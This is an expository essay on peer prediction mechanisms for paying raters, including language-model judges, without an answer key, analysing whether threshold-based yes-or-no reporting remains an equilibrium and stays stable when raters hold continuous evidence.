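# Peer prediction with yes-or-no verdicts: does truthfulness survive when raters see continuous evidence?

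## Scoring raters when there is no answer key

Peer prediction methods score the judgments of people or AI systems when nobody has the right answers. A rater's score depends on how their report compares with another rater's report on the same item. Economists and computer scientists developed these methods for product reviews, image labels and peer-graded essays, and some researchers now use them to score language models.

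In a typical panel, each reviewer, human or AI, passes or flags items from a long queue, such as posts on a website or answers from a chatbot. Whoever runs the panel would like to reward careful and honest reviewers, but often has no correct verdicts to compare theirs with. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that gave peer prediction its name, list several reasons. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The relevant fact may be private, since only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. It may become known too late to motivate anybody. Or the rater may control the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome match her rating by rating the candidate badly.

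AI systems now do a good deal of this reviewing. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes language models judging text summaries, evaluating safety and labelling data, and observes that safety evaluations often reduce harm to a binary judgement. People typically check such a judge by correlating its scores with a reference metric. When they have no reference, they rely on agreement between judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, needed a judge for an AI dental hygiene coach but had no expert grades. They kept a locally run judge if, on at least four of seven metrics, they could not distinguish its agreement with two commercial models from those models' agreement with each other. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings with voting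 rules. Developers also filter training data by consensus, keeping an example only when enough judges agree on it.

Such agreement is much stronger evidence in some cases than in others. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores that 12 AI agents gave each other closely tracked their labelled accuracy on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark (a correlation of 0.90). But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten judges shared so many errors that their votes carried about as much statistical information as those of 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, each more than 90% accurate, shared their remaining errors even more strongly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

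These projects use agreement as a measurement, while peer prediction pays raters based on their agreement with other raters, or on something built from it. This gives raters a reason to report whatever they expect to pay best, even if they don't believe it. The theory is mostly about whether payments can be designed to remove this incentive.

### Signals, reports and payments

A rater's *signal* is their private evidence about an item. The rater submits a *report*, or verdict, of either H (high, yes, flag) or L (low, no, pass). The rater's score depends on the report of another rater, called the *peer*.

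Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, count points, status or part of a course grade as payment, as long as the rater's benefit rises in proportion to the amount and the rater has no other stake in the report. The theory therefore doesn't cover a diner who wants to send business to a particular restaurant. For a language model in training, the reward signal serves as the payment.

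Before seeing an item, all raters are assumed to share the same beliefs about how items vary and how evidence arises from them. These shared beliefs are the *common prior*. Two raters can still reach different beliefs, because each sees a different signal and updates on it. A rater who sees strong evidence against an item will usually think it likelier that the peer saw some too. Peer-prediction payments rely entirely on this link between a rater's own signal and their guess about the peer. The common prior is a strong assumption. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which scores and trains language models by peer prediction, calls it unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use, since people have different life experiences and models have different training data.

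A *strategy* is a rule that turns each possible signal into a report. A set of strategies, one for each rater, is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if no rater, whatever signal they receive, can expect a higher payment from a different report while the others keep to their strategies. (Some writers call this a "correlated equilibrium", because the private information concerns the item and not the rater's own payoffs.) Equilibrium alone can be a weak requirement. Miller and colleagues note that if nobody is paid, every set of strategies is an equilibrium, including honest reporting, because no report changes a rater's payment. Designers therefore want a *strict* equilibrium, in which a rater who departs from their strategy expects a lower payment.

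The main tool for building such payments is the *proper scoring rule*. This is a payment for a probability forecast, and Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, define it by one property: forecasters get the highest expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. A forecaster states a probability p that the outcome will be H and receives

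S = 2p·1[H] − p²

where 1[H] equals 1 if the outcome is H and 0 if it is not. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is q. The expected score is then 2pq − p², which is the same as q² − (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is a penalty equal to the squared distance between forecast and belief, so p = q is the unique best choice. With a real belief of 30%, an honest forecast earns 0.09 on average, a forecast of 50% earns 0.05, and a forecast of zero earns nothing.

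A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against, and the panel has none. Peer prediction uses a peer's report in place of the outcome. In the first such mechanism, which Miller and colleagues proposed, the rater does not have to state a probability, because the operator calculates one from the rater's report.

### Two meanings of "truthful"

In most of this literature, a rater is truthful if their report equals their signal. A rater who saw H reports H, and one who saw L reports L. A mechanism is truthful if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report this way. Some authors add stronger conditions, for instance that no other equilibrium pays more. Qiu and colleagues apply almost the same definition to language models. Each model has a private answer, and it is honest if it gives that answer.

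The definition works only if the possible signals and the possible reports are the same set. They nearly are for some questions, such as whether a link opens, where the evidence is itself a yes or a no. But someone who reads an essay, a chatbot transcript or a grant proposal forms an impression that varies by degree, and then has to report it as a yes or a no. The same is true of a language model that processes a long transcript before giving a one-word verdict.

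*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines the case where the signal is a real number but the report is still H or L. The strict definition no longer applies. A rater with a signal of 2.41 cannot report 2.41, and neither H nor L equals it, so the statement "this rater reported her signal" is undefined rather than false.

Honesty can instead be defined by a rule for which signals count as H. The natural rule is a *threshold*, written τ. A rater reports H if her signal lies above τ and L otherwise. For example, a teacher might announce that an essay is satisfactory if its quality is above 0.7. The threshold that the designer announces is the *intended threshold*, and it fixes what H and L are supposed to mean. A rater is truthful in this second sense if she follows it. The question about a mechanism is then whether it is in a rater's interest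 to apply the announced threshold if everyone else does, rather than whether raters report what they saw.

Miller and colleagues recognized part of this in 2004. They said they were concerned with raters who withhold bad news, "whatever threshold is in use", which leaves open how the threshold is set and whether it stays the same. They also briefly discussed coarse reports based on rich evidence.

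A rater with continuous evidence knows more than whether her signal is above or below τ. If we label every signal above τ as H and every signal below it as L, a rater just above τ and one far above it both hold H. But they have quite different expectations about the peer, and the payment depends on the peer, so the old proofs for two signals don't carry over through this relabeling. We need numbers to see how much this matters.

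### A model with numbers for signals

Frongillo and colleagues use a simple model, in which each rater's signal is

X = Z + noise

Here Z is a component that all raters of the item share, and each rater's noise is independent. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so each signal has variance 2. Half of that variance is shared, so two raters' signals for the same item have a correlation of 1/2. The general version lets the two components have different variances.

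Z is whatever the raters perceive alike, which can differ from the item's true quality, or true badness in the case of flagging. If ten AI judges have the same blind spot, the blind spot is part of Z. A payment that compares raters with each other cannot be used to distinguish their shared errors from the item's true quality, and even a perfect one would draw out only the shared impression.

The model represents each rater's evidence as a single number, which suits a scale from bad to good but not a choice between cat, dog and fish. Frongillo and colleagues themselves say that three numbers might work better for such a choice. The model also leaves out irrelevant details that all raters can see, such as the first word of an essay, which they could use to coordinate their verdicts. Still, it is a reasonable first approximation for graders who place work on something like a bell curve, and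 it gives exact formulas.

When a rater sees the signal x, her best guess for Z is x/2, with a remaining variance of 1/2, because half of the variation in signals is noise. The peer's signal, X′, adds independent noise of variance 1 to Z, so given x it has a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 3/2. Φ denotes the cumulative standard normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls at or below a given value. The theory relies mainly on three quantities.

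**P(τ; x)** is the chance, in the eyes of a rater with signal x, that the peer's signal is at most τ. If the peer uses the threshold τ, this is the chance that the peer reports L:

P(τ; x) = Φ((τ − x/2) / √1.5)

**F(τ)** is the chance that a signal picked at random is at most τ. It is the share of L reports when everyone uses τ:

F(τ) = Φ(τ / √2)

**G(τ)** is the same chance as judged by the *marginal rater*, whose own signal lies exactly at the threshold. To get it, put x = τ in the first formula:

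G(τ) = P(τ; τ) = Φ(τ / √6)

F describes the crowd, and G describes what the member who finds it hardest to choose between H and L believes about the others.

### Flagging the worst 5%

Suppose a designer wants to flag the 5% of items whose signals look most worrying. The threshold must then satisfy F(τ) = 0.95. The 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution is 1.645, and multiplying by √2 gives τ ≈ 2.33.

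The marginal rater has a signal of 2.33. She knows that a signal this extreme is partly noise, so she estimates the shared component at only about 1.16. The peer would need a signal above 2.33 to flag, which is 0.95 standard deviations above what she expects. G(2.33) is about 0.83, so she puts the chance that the peer flags at about 17%. That is more than three times the chance for an item picked at random, but she still thinks a pass is far more likely. The same formula gives other raters' beliefs.

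| Rater's signal | Share of signals higher than this | Chance that the peer flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 24% | 7% |
| 2.33 (the threshold) | 5% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 39% |

The values in the right-hand column rise smoothly through the threshold. Raters at 2.32 and 2.34 have practically the same belief, but the designer intends them to give opposite reports.

In the binary-signal model, by contrast, a rater learns only which side of 2.33 her evidence fell on. A rater who knows only "H" averages over everyone above the line and puts the chance of a flag from her peer at about 24%, while one who knows only "L" puts it at about 4%. A payment rule can exploit this wide gap.

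A payment rule's *cut-off belief* is the probability of an H from the peer above which H becomes the better report. In the binary-signal model, any cut-off belief between 4% and 24% makes both kinds of rater follow instructions. With real-valued signals, only one value works. Raters just above the line between H and L must prefer H, and raters just below it must prefer L. Their beliefs are almost the same, so a rater exactly on the line must be indifferent, which requires the cut-off belief to equal that rater's own belief, 17%.

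A threshold is a *threshold equilibrium* if it meets this test for every signal, meaning that no rater gains by departing from it when all the others use it. The same indifference condition applies to any finite threshold, with 1 − G(τ) in place of 17%. Raters can also use infinite thresholds, passing every item at τ = +∞ or flagging every item at τ = −∞. An equilibrium of that kind is called *blind agreement*, and its reports carry no information about the items.

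### Drift and stability

If the designer announces a threshold of 2.33 but the payment rule has the wrong cut-off belief, raters do better by using a different threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cut-off is 10%, which is comfortably inside the binary-signal window. A rater whose signal is exactly 2.33 believes there is a 17% chance that her peer will flag, so she strictly prefers to flag. So do raters with lower signals, down to about 1.51, where the belief falls to 10%. In this model a higher signal always raises the chance that the peer flags, so a rater who prefers to flag at one signal also prefers to flag at every higher one, and the best response to a threshold is another threshold. Here the best response to 2.33 is about 1.51, at which a rater flags 14% of items instead of 5%.

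Not everybody will notice this straight away. Frongillo and colleagues assume that the designer announces a starting threshold and that in each short period a small random fraction of raters, Δt, switches to the best response, written τ̂, while the rest carry on as before. The new threshold is a weighted average:

τ(t + Δt) = Δt·τ̂(t) + (1 − Δt)·τ(t)

As the periods get shorter, this becomes the *adjustment process*

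τ̇ = τ̂ − τ

where τ̇ is the speed at which the threshold moves. In words, the threshold drifts toward the current best response, quickly if that is far away and slowly if it is near. If a tenth of the raters switch in the example, the average threshold slips from 2.33 to 2.24. Then the best response has to be worked out afresh, because raters now face a slightly different crowd.

The authors concede that this is a simplification. A crowd in which nine-tenths use 2.33 and one-tenth use 1.51 flags 5.9% of items, while a crowd in which everyone uses 2.24 flags 5.6%. They accept the inaccuracy because they care more about where raters end up than about the exact route. They also offer another reading of the equation, in which the raters nearest the threshold move first because they have the strongest incentive to change their reports. Both readings assume that raters respond to payments at all,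 which is an assumption about behaviour that algebra can't verify.

At an equilibrium, τ̂ = τ, so the process leaves the threshold where it is. The equilibrium is *stable* if the process brings the threshold back after any small enough disturbance, and *unstable* if every disturbance, however small, sends the threshold further away. In practice one expects to find only stable equilibria, just as one expects to find a ball at the bottom of a bowl and not balanced on top of a hill.

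Frongillo and colleagues use this distinction to determine which equilibria a designer can hope to see. The equilibria depend on the joint distribution of signals, which the designer typically doesn't know perfectly. If the raters' noise in the flagging example has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the top 5% of signals begins at 2.57. The marginal rater there puts the chance of a flag from the peer at 14%, so a payment tuned to 17% would be miscalibrated. A designer could easily make an error of that size with real reviewers, whose noise nobody has measured. The raters' own adjustments would correct a small error in the announced threshold near a stable equilibrium but enlarge it near an unstable one.

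## The original peer-prediction method and its proof

In Miller and colleagues' method, a rater reports only what she saw. The operator uses her report to forecast what a peer will report, and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) circulated an earlier version, which paid buyers for how well their reports predicted a later buyer's report. Most later work starts from the final article, published in *Management Science* in 2005.

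Each item has one of finitely many types, such as good or bad, and a rater sees one of finitely many signals. The method assumes that everybody, including the operator, knows the prior probability p(t) of each type t and the chance f(s|t) that a rater sees signal s when the type is t. Every signal is possible for every type. Given the type, the raters' signals are independent draws from the same distribution.

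With these numbers, the operator can use Bayes' rule to work out what a rater who saw s should believe about the peer. The chance that the peer saw s′ is

g(s′|s) = Σₜ f(s′|t) · f(s|t) p(t) / Pr(s)

The method works only if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, a condition Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They prove that it almost always holds in their model. This is because two signals can imply the same belief only if the probabilities satisfy an exact equation, and a slight change in the prior would make that equation false.

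### A worked example

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater receives the signal h with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad, so the overall probability of h is 0.65.

A rater who sees l now thinks the product is probably bad, with only a 21% chance of being good. The peer's chance of seeing h is therefore 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 0.54. After h, the same calculation gives 0.71. (The 2004 working paper misprints this as 0.51 in one line, but uses 0.71 afterwards.)

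Even the rater who saw l thinks the peer more likely saw h, because h is common. If the operator paid her for matching the peer, she would report h. Instead, the operator pays her by a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues illustrate the method with the logarithmic rule, under which her payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's report. Qiu and colleagues use the same rule to score language models.

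Since the forecast depends only on the report, the whole scheme fits in a small table of payments:

| | Peer reports h | Peer reports l |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports h | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Rater reports l | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

The payments are all negative, but the operator can add a constant to them without changing anyone's incentives. A rater who saw l expects −0.69 if she reports l and −0.75 if she reports h, so she prefers to be honest. A rater who saw h expects −0.60 if she reports h and −0.67 if she reports l, so she does too. The rater doesn't have to do this arithmetic, as long as she trusts the operator to do it properly and believes her peer is honest.

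### The proof, line by line

Miller and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that there are payments under which truthful reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. For each rater, pick a peer, whom they call the *reference rater*.
2. If the rater reports a and the peer reports b, pay the rater R(b|a), where R is a strictly proper scoring rule applied to the forecast g(·|a). This already assumes that every report names a signal. A report of "H" that covers many signals has no single forecast attached to it, so the operator would have to choose one to stand for all of them.
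3. Suppose that the peer is honest, so that b is the peer's signal. The forecast g was a forecast of signals, and it can serve as a forecast of reports only because the two are the same thing.
4. By stochastic relevance, each signal that the rater might see gives her a different belief about b.
5. If the rater saw s, her expected payment from reporting a is Σ R(b|a) g(b|s), summed over the possible values of b. A strictly proper rule makes this largest when the forecast equals her belief, g(·|s). She gets exactly that forecast by reporting s, so honesty is her unique best reply.

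The assumption in step 3 is easy to relax. If the operator knows the threshold that peers use, he can forecast their yes-or-no reports instead of their signals. Step 5 is harder to fix. A rater in the flagging example who sees 2.41 has her own belief about the peer, and neither H nor L produces a forecast that matches it. Properness guarantees that the forecast matching her belief has a higher expected score than any other, but it doesn't determine which of two incorrect forecasts scores better.

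Miller and colleagues describe this danger in general terms near the end of their paper. If a rater has information that the operator doesn't ask for, and it helps her predict the next report, she may be tempted to distort the report she does give. Their example is an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who also has some idea of how computer scientists will see a proposal. They suggest adding questions until no useful information is left unreported. When raters turn a graded signal into a yes-or-no verdict, the unreported information is how far the signal lies from the line. This almost always helps predict the peer's report, and to collect it the operator would have to ask for the signal's value.

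The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria. If everybody in the example reports h regardless of what they saw, each earns −0.34, while honest raters earn −0.63 on average. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, counted between seven and nine equilibria when there are two signals, including the two in which all raters give the same report whatever they saw. They make honesty pay best by choosing the scoring rule carefully and fining a rater whenever all the *other* raters agree. The fine doesn't distort her report, because she can't affect whether she pays it. But the panel has to be large enough that honest raters are rarely unanimous.

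### Continuous signals with continuous reports

Miller and colleagues then consider signals that are real numbers. Their results still hold if reports are real numbers too, with densities replacing probabilities and integrals replacing sums. The logarithmic payment becomes the logarithm of the forecast density at the peer's reported number. Step 5 still holds because each report corresponds to exactly one signal.

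In the flagging model, a rater who reports r is in effect forecasting a normal distribution with mean r/2 and variance 3/2. If her signal is x, she loses (x − r)²/12 on average compared with reporting honestly. Honesty is therefore strictly best, but the incentive to be exact is weak. She loses 0.083 on average if she exaggerates by a full unit, and less than 0.001 if she exaggerates by a tenth of a unit.

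In the paper's own normal-distribution example, raters can make their signals more precise by putting in more effort, and they report both the signal and its precision. Miller and colleagues compare three proper scoring rules, each scaled to induce the same effort. Payments under the logarithmic rule have about a fifth less variance than under the quadratic rule (the Brier score, up to scaling) or the spherical rule. But logarithmic payments have no lower limit, which is a problem if raters can't pay large penalties.

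This part of the working paper miscalculates the precision (one divided by the variance) of a rater's belief about the peer's signal. It adds the precisions of the prior, her own signal and the peer's signal, which would make the variance 1/3 in the flagging model. The correct variance is 3/2, because her remaining uncertainty about the shared component (1/2) adds to the peer's noise (1). The correction changes the payments under all three rules by the same factor, so the comparison between the rules does not change.

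### "Eliciting Coarse Reports"

The next part of the paper addresses the problem of raters who have detailed evidence but can give only coarse verdicts. The authors observe that a full account of a restaurant visit might take pages, but readers want one to five stars. They ask when an operator can get raters to choose the permitted report closest to what they saw.

Their result has fairly narrow assumptions. Signals lie between 0 and 1, and products are either good or bad. A higher signal is always stronger evidence of a good product, meaning that the ratio f(s|good)/f(s|bad) strictly increases in s. The operator and the raters know both densities and the prior, as before. Proposition 3 states that for any whole number L, there is *some* way to divide the signals into L intervals, and some set of payments, such that it is a Nash equilibrium for every rater to report the interval that contains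 her signal.

The proof constructs the intervals by dividing the range of probabilities that the product is good, from 0 to 1, into L equal bins. A higher signal always means a higher probability, so each bin corresponds to an interval of signals, though these intervals usually have unequal lengths. When a rater reports a bin, the operator treats her belief as the bin's midpoint. He calculates what a rater with that belief would expect the peer to report, and scores this forecast with the quadratic rule.

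The quadratic rule fills the gap in step 5 because the expected loss from a wrong forecast equals its squared distance from the rater's real belief, as the formula for the Brier score showed. The nearer of two wrong forecasts therefore has the higher expected payment. Economists call such a rule *effective*. The logarithmic rule is not effective for any measure of distance. With only two types, the distance between two beliefs about the peer's report is proportional to the distance between the underlying beliefs about the product. The rater therefore does best by picking the midpoint nearest to her belief about the product, which is the midpoint of the bin containing that belief.

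A made-up example shows why the midpoints matter. Suppose that 20% of products are good, and the signal densities are 2s for good products and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. With two bins, H means "more likely good than bad", which a rater believes when her signal is above 0.8. The peer then reports H with probability 0.36 for a good product and 0.04 for a bad one. The operator scores a report of H as a forecast that the peer will report H with probability 0.28, and a report of L as a forecast of 0.12. A rater switches from L to H when her own probability that the peer will report H passes 0.20, halfway between the two forecasts. A rater whose signal is 0.8 holds exactly that belief, so the threshold stays at 0.8.

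Now suppose the operator uses the two-signal method instead, treating H and L as the only signals. The average belief that the peer reports H is 0.26 among raters above the line and 0.09 among those below it, so the halfway point is now 0.17. Raters with signals between about 0.74 and 0.8 would rather report H even though they are below the line, so the announced threshold fails.

The appendix proof has two flaws, both repairable. When it calculates the probability that the peer reports each bin, it integrates the densities between the limits of the belief bins instead of the limits of the signal intervals. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on these values, so the result still holds. The proof also assumes that raters' beliefs cover the whole range from 0 to 1. If good products are rare and the evidence is weak, there may be no signal that makes a rater think a product is more likely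 good than bad. With two bins, every rater then reports L, so the equilibrium satisfies the proposition but the reports carry no information. Dividing only the range of beliefs that raters can reach avoids this.

Miller and colleagues leave open whether an operator can elicit honest coarse reports in more complex settings. Proposition 3 doesn't cover the flagging model, for instance, because the shared component in that model can take any value, so there are infinitely many types.

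### Was the idea new in 2025?

Frongillo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is novel to assume that raters have a "fundamentally richer signal than they are asked to reveal". This is wrong, because Miller and colleagues made the assumption explicitly about two decades earlier, in "Eliciting Coarse Reports", and proved a positive result from it. Frongillo and colleagues neither cite that work nor analyse its mechanism. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, also allow the requested report to be any function of the signal, including a threshold.

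Their analysis does go well beyond the earlier work, though. Miller and colleagues assume an operator who knows the whole distribution, and show that he can make some set of intervals work. Frongillo and colleagues study popular payment rules that don't require this knowledge, and ask which thresholds can survive under each. They also ask which thresholds are stable. Miller and colleagues don't consider stability, and the older mechanism does badly on it.

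### Every payment table has a cut-off

The calculations in this part and the next don't appear in any of these papers, but they need only a little algebra. Write u(r, r′) for the payment to a rater who reports r when the peer reports r′, and let q be her probability that the peer reports H. Two differences determine her choice:

A = u(H,H) − u(L,H), her gain from reporting H when the peer reports H

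B = u(L,L) − u(H,L), her gain from reporting L when the peer reports L

If both are positive, H is the better report whenever qA > (1 − q)B, or in other words whenever q is above the cut-off belief

c = B / (A + B)

In Miller and colleagues' example, the logarithmic table gives A = 0.28 and B = 0.48, so c is about 0.63. With the quadratic rule, the cut-off is halfway between 0.54 and 0.71, or about 0.62. Paying 1 for a match and 0 otherwise gives c = 1/2, which is below both beliefs, so the rater with l lies. Multiplying every payment by the same positive number leaves c unchanged, so an operator can't fix a wrong cut-off by scaling up the payments.

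Kong and colleagues call this number the break-even point. They prove that with two positively correlated signals and a strictly proper rule, it lies strictly between the beliefs of the two kinds of rater. Any strictly proper rule therefore works when raters have only two such signals. With real-valued signals, the break-even point has to equal the marginal rater's belief, and the original construction does not ensure this.

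A designer who knows the distribution can ensure it directly. The marginal rater at τ thinks that the peer reports H with probability 1 − G(τ), so the designer sets

c = 1 − G(τ)

One table that does this pays 1 − c when both raters report H, c when both report L, and nothing when they disagree. If a rater's belief that the peer will report H always rises with the rater's own signal, then raters with signals above τ have beliefs above c and prefer to report H, while those with signals below τ prefer L. The designer can therefore make any finite threshold an equilibrium, however many types there are. For yes-or-no reports on a single scale, this answers the question Miller and colleagues left open, if the designer knows the distribution.

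To flag the worst 5% of items in the running example, the designer needs a cut-off of 17%. He could get it by paying 0.83 for two matching flags and 0.17 for two matching passes. If he instead follows the original recipe with the Brier score, treating H and L as the only signals, the cut-off is about 14%, halfway between the average beliefs above and below the line (24% and 4%). This is too low because most raters below the line are far below it, which lowers their average. The logarithmic score gives an even lower cut-off.

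Suppose that everyone else uses the announced threshold of 2.33. A rater then does best as follows:

| Payment rule | Cut-off belief | Lowest signal worth flagging | Share of items she flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the marginal rater | 17% | 2.33 | 5% |
| Brier, by the original recipe | 14% | 2.03 | 7.6% |
| Logarithmic, by the original recipe | 12% | 1.73 | 11% |

The misreporting is modest so far. Raters with ordinary items don't flag them, and a designer might accept 7.6% instead of 5%. But each rater is responding to a crowd that still uses a threshold of 2.33, and the crowd's behavior changes as raters change their thresholds.

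### Why the right cut-off is not enough

Suppose the designer has tuned the table so that τ is an equilibrium, but the crowd uses a slightly different threshold t. In the normal model, let ρ be the correlation between two raters' signals. A rater with signal x expects the peer's signal to be ρx, with a spread that doesn't depend on x. Her belief about the peer's report therefore depends only on t − ρx, the gap between the crowd's threshold and her expectation.

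At the equilibrium, the marginal rater's distance is τ − ρτ. This is the distance at which a rater is indifferent, because the table is fixed. So when the crowd uses t, the indifferent rater is the one with t − ρx = τ − ρτ, which gives the best response

x = τ + (t − τ)/ρ

The correlation is less than 1, so dividing by it makes the error bigger. At a correlation of 1/2 the error doubles, so if the crowd's threshold is 0.1 too low, each rater wants hers to be 0.2 too low. This is because a rater's expectation of her peer's signal changes by only half as much as her own signal. If the crowd lowers its threshold by 0.1, her expectation must also be 0.1 lower for her to be indifferent, which requires her own signal to be 0.2 lower.

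In the adjustment process, where raters gradually switch to their best response, the gap t − τ grows at a rate of 1/ρ − 1 times its current size. Every finite equilibrium of a fixed payment table is therefore unstable in this model. More accurate raters slow this growth but can't reverse it. At a correlation of 0.9, each best response still widens the gap by 11%.

This makes the Brier table look much worse. Its cut-off of 14% has an equilibrium at a threshold of 2.63, where raters flag about 3% of items. The announced threshold of 2.33 is below this equilibrium, so the raters' threshold falls further away from it. If a tenth of the raters switch in each round, the threshold passes 1.85 after ten rounds, when raters flag roughly 10% of items. After 23 rounds they flag about half, and eventually they flag everything. If the designer had announced a threshold above 2.63, raters would end up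 flagging nothing.

Perfect tuning would avoid this only if the designer's model were also perfect. If the raters' noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the earlier example, the worst 5% of signals begins at 2.57, but a table tuned to 17% has its equilibrium at 2.29. Raters told to flag the worst 5% start above the equilibrium, so they raise their threshold further. Their best response is at first to flag only 2.9% of items, and over time they stop flagging.

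The operator could recalculate the payments as the crowd's threshold moves, but this wouldn't restore the announced threshold of 2.33. If he keeps matching the cut-off to the current marginal rater's belief, every threshold becomes an equilibrium as soon as the crowd reaches it, so raters have no incentive to return. If he keeps applying the original Brier recipe, the cut-off stays slightly below the marginal rater's belief while the threshold is positive. At a threshold of 1, for example, the cut-off is 32% and the belief is 34%. Raters therefore drift towards a threshold of zero, where they flag half of all items.

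The instability also occurs outside the normal model. Frongillo and colleagues prove, for a cut-off of 1/2, that an equilibrium is unstable wherever G is increasing, and the same argument works for any fixed cut-off. The 2004 construction for coarse reports also gives an unstable equilibrium in the example with 20% good products. If the crowd's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75, the best response is about 0.70, so the error doubles there too. G can decrease when signals fall into well-separated clusters, which makes the evidence close to a yes or a no already. A threshold in the gap between two clusters can then be stable.

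### What a designer has to know

Zheng and colleagues generalize the cut-off argument. They show that, for payments that depend on reports about a single item, an operator can make truthful reporting strictly optimal if and only if raters' beliefs about their peers fit into the right cells of a *power diagram*. A power diagram uses flat boundaries to divide the space of possible beliefs into cells, each containing the beliefs for which one report pays best. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) states the same criterion for reports that name the signal. When a rater reports yes or no and the operator pays her according to one peer's yes or no, her belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and the diagram has two cells that meet at c.

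The criterion also covers a designer who is unsure of the distribution, but the same payments must then work for every distribution he considers possible. Suppose he wants the worst 5% flagged and knows everything about the distribution except whether the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 1.2, which is much less uncertainty than real designers usually face. If it is 1.2, a rater just above the line thinks the peer will flag with probability 14%, and she should flag. If it is 1, a rater just below the line thinks the probability is 17%, and she should pass. No cut-off separates them, because the rater who should pass has the higher belief. So no payment based on one peer's verdict on the same item can make this threshold an equilibrium in both cases.

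Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, observe that existing guarantees can fail when raters see more than they report. They get around this by asking raters to rank several items and paying them for each pair they put in the same order as a peer. A rater who finds two items exactly equal has no reason to expect the peer to favour either, so she assigns probability 1/2 to each order. The cut-off for agreement payments is also 1/2, so the payments are correctly tuned without anyone having to estimate anything.

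In the flagging model, a rater who sees one item as worse by a full unit expects the peer to agree with probability 61%. If the difference is tiny, the probability is just above 50%. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is an equilibrium for a broad class of models, including this one, even when some raters' signals are noisier than others'. The main condition is symmetry, meaning that before anyone looks, no item is more likely than another to be good, and the noise affects all items in the same way. The guarantee is stronger than the one in Proposition 1 because honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance as lying of earning any given amount or more, so it also suits raters who dislike risk.

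The result extends to sets of a fixed size, so an operator can ask each rater to pick the worst five items in a batch of a hundred. This keeps the share of flags from drifting. Raters could still all name the same five items without looking, so Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the items separately for each rater. But the standard for a flag can change from batch to batch, because each rater must flag five items whether the batch contains no bad items or twenty.

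## Paying raters for agreement

The simplest way to pay raters is to give each rater 1 if her report matches a peer's report on the same item and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this *output agreement*. The best-known example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when both type the same word. Waggoner and Chen report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013) that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images. Employers on crowdsourcing sites can also pay workers for matching each other, and some AI developers reward a language model when its answer matches a majority vote.

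Output agreement is attractive because the operator doesn't need to know how signals are distributed or make forecasts that could be wrong. But the cut-off belief is always 1/2, so he can't adjust it to suit the threshold he wants.

### The condition for two signals

Suppose first that raters see only H or L, and that peers report honestly. A rater who saw H then matches her peer with probability Pr(H|H) if she reports H, and with probability 1 − Pr(H|H) if she reports L. The same reasoning applies to L, so honesty is a strict equilibrium when

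Pr(H|H) > 1/2 and Pr(L|L) > 1/2

Paying for agreement elicits truthful reports only if each signal makes the same signal in a peer more likely than not. This condition is stricter than a positive correlation between raters. In the example where the designer wants to flag the worst 5% of items, a rater who knows only "H" thinks her peer will flag the item with probability 24%. That is almost five times the base rate but still below half, so she does better by passing it. Agreement payments therefore fail in this example even if raters have binary signals.

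Both conditions are easier to meet when questions are more balanced. In the normal model with a correlation of 1/2 between raters, they hold for any threshold between about −0.86 and 0.86. A designer who believed the binary-signal proof would conclude that he could ask raters to flag any share of items between 27% and 73%.

### Real-valued signals leave one threshold

Frongillo and colleagues prove that almost none of these thresholds are equilibria when signals are real numbers. A finite threshold τ can be an equilibrium only if G(τ) = 1/2, so a rater with signal τ must think her peer equally likely to report H and L. This is the usual indifference condition with a cut-off belief of 1/2. The proof assumes only that P(τ; x), the probability that a rater with signal x assigns to her peer reporting L, is continuous in x. In equilibrium, this probability must be at least 1/2 for signals up to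 τ, where raters should report L, and at most 1/2 for signals above τ, so it is exactly 1/2 at τ.

The converse also depends on what raters away from the threshold believe. Frongillo and colleagues require *single crossing*, meaning that as x increases, P(τ; x) passes through 1/2 only once, from above to below. If G(τ) = 1/2, the crossing is at τ, so every rater below τ prefers L and every rater above it prefers H. No rater can then gain from any other strategy, including one that doesn't use a threshold.

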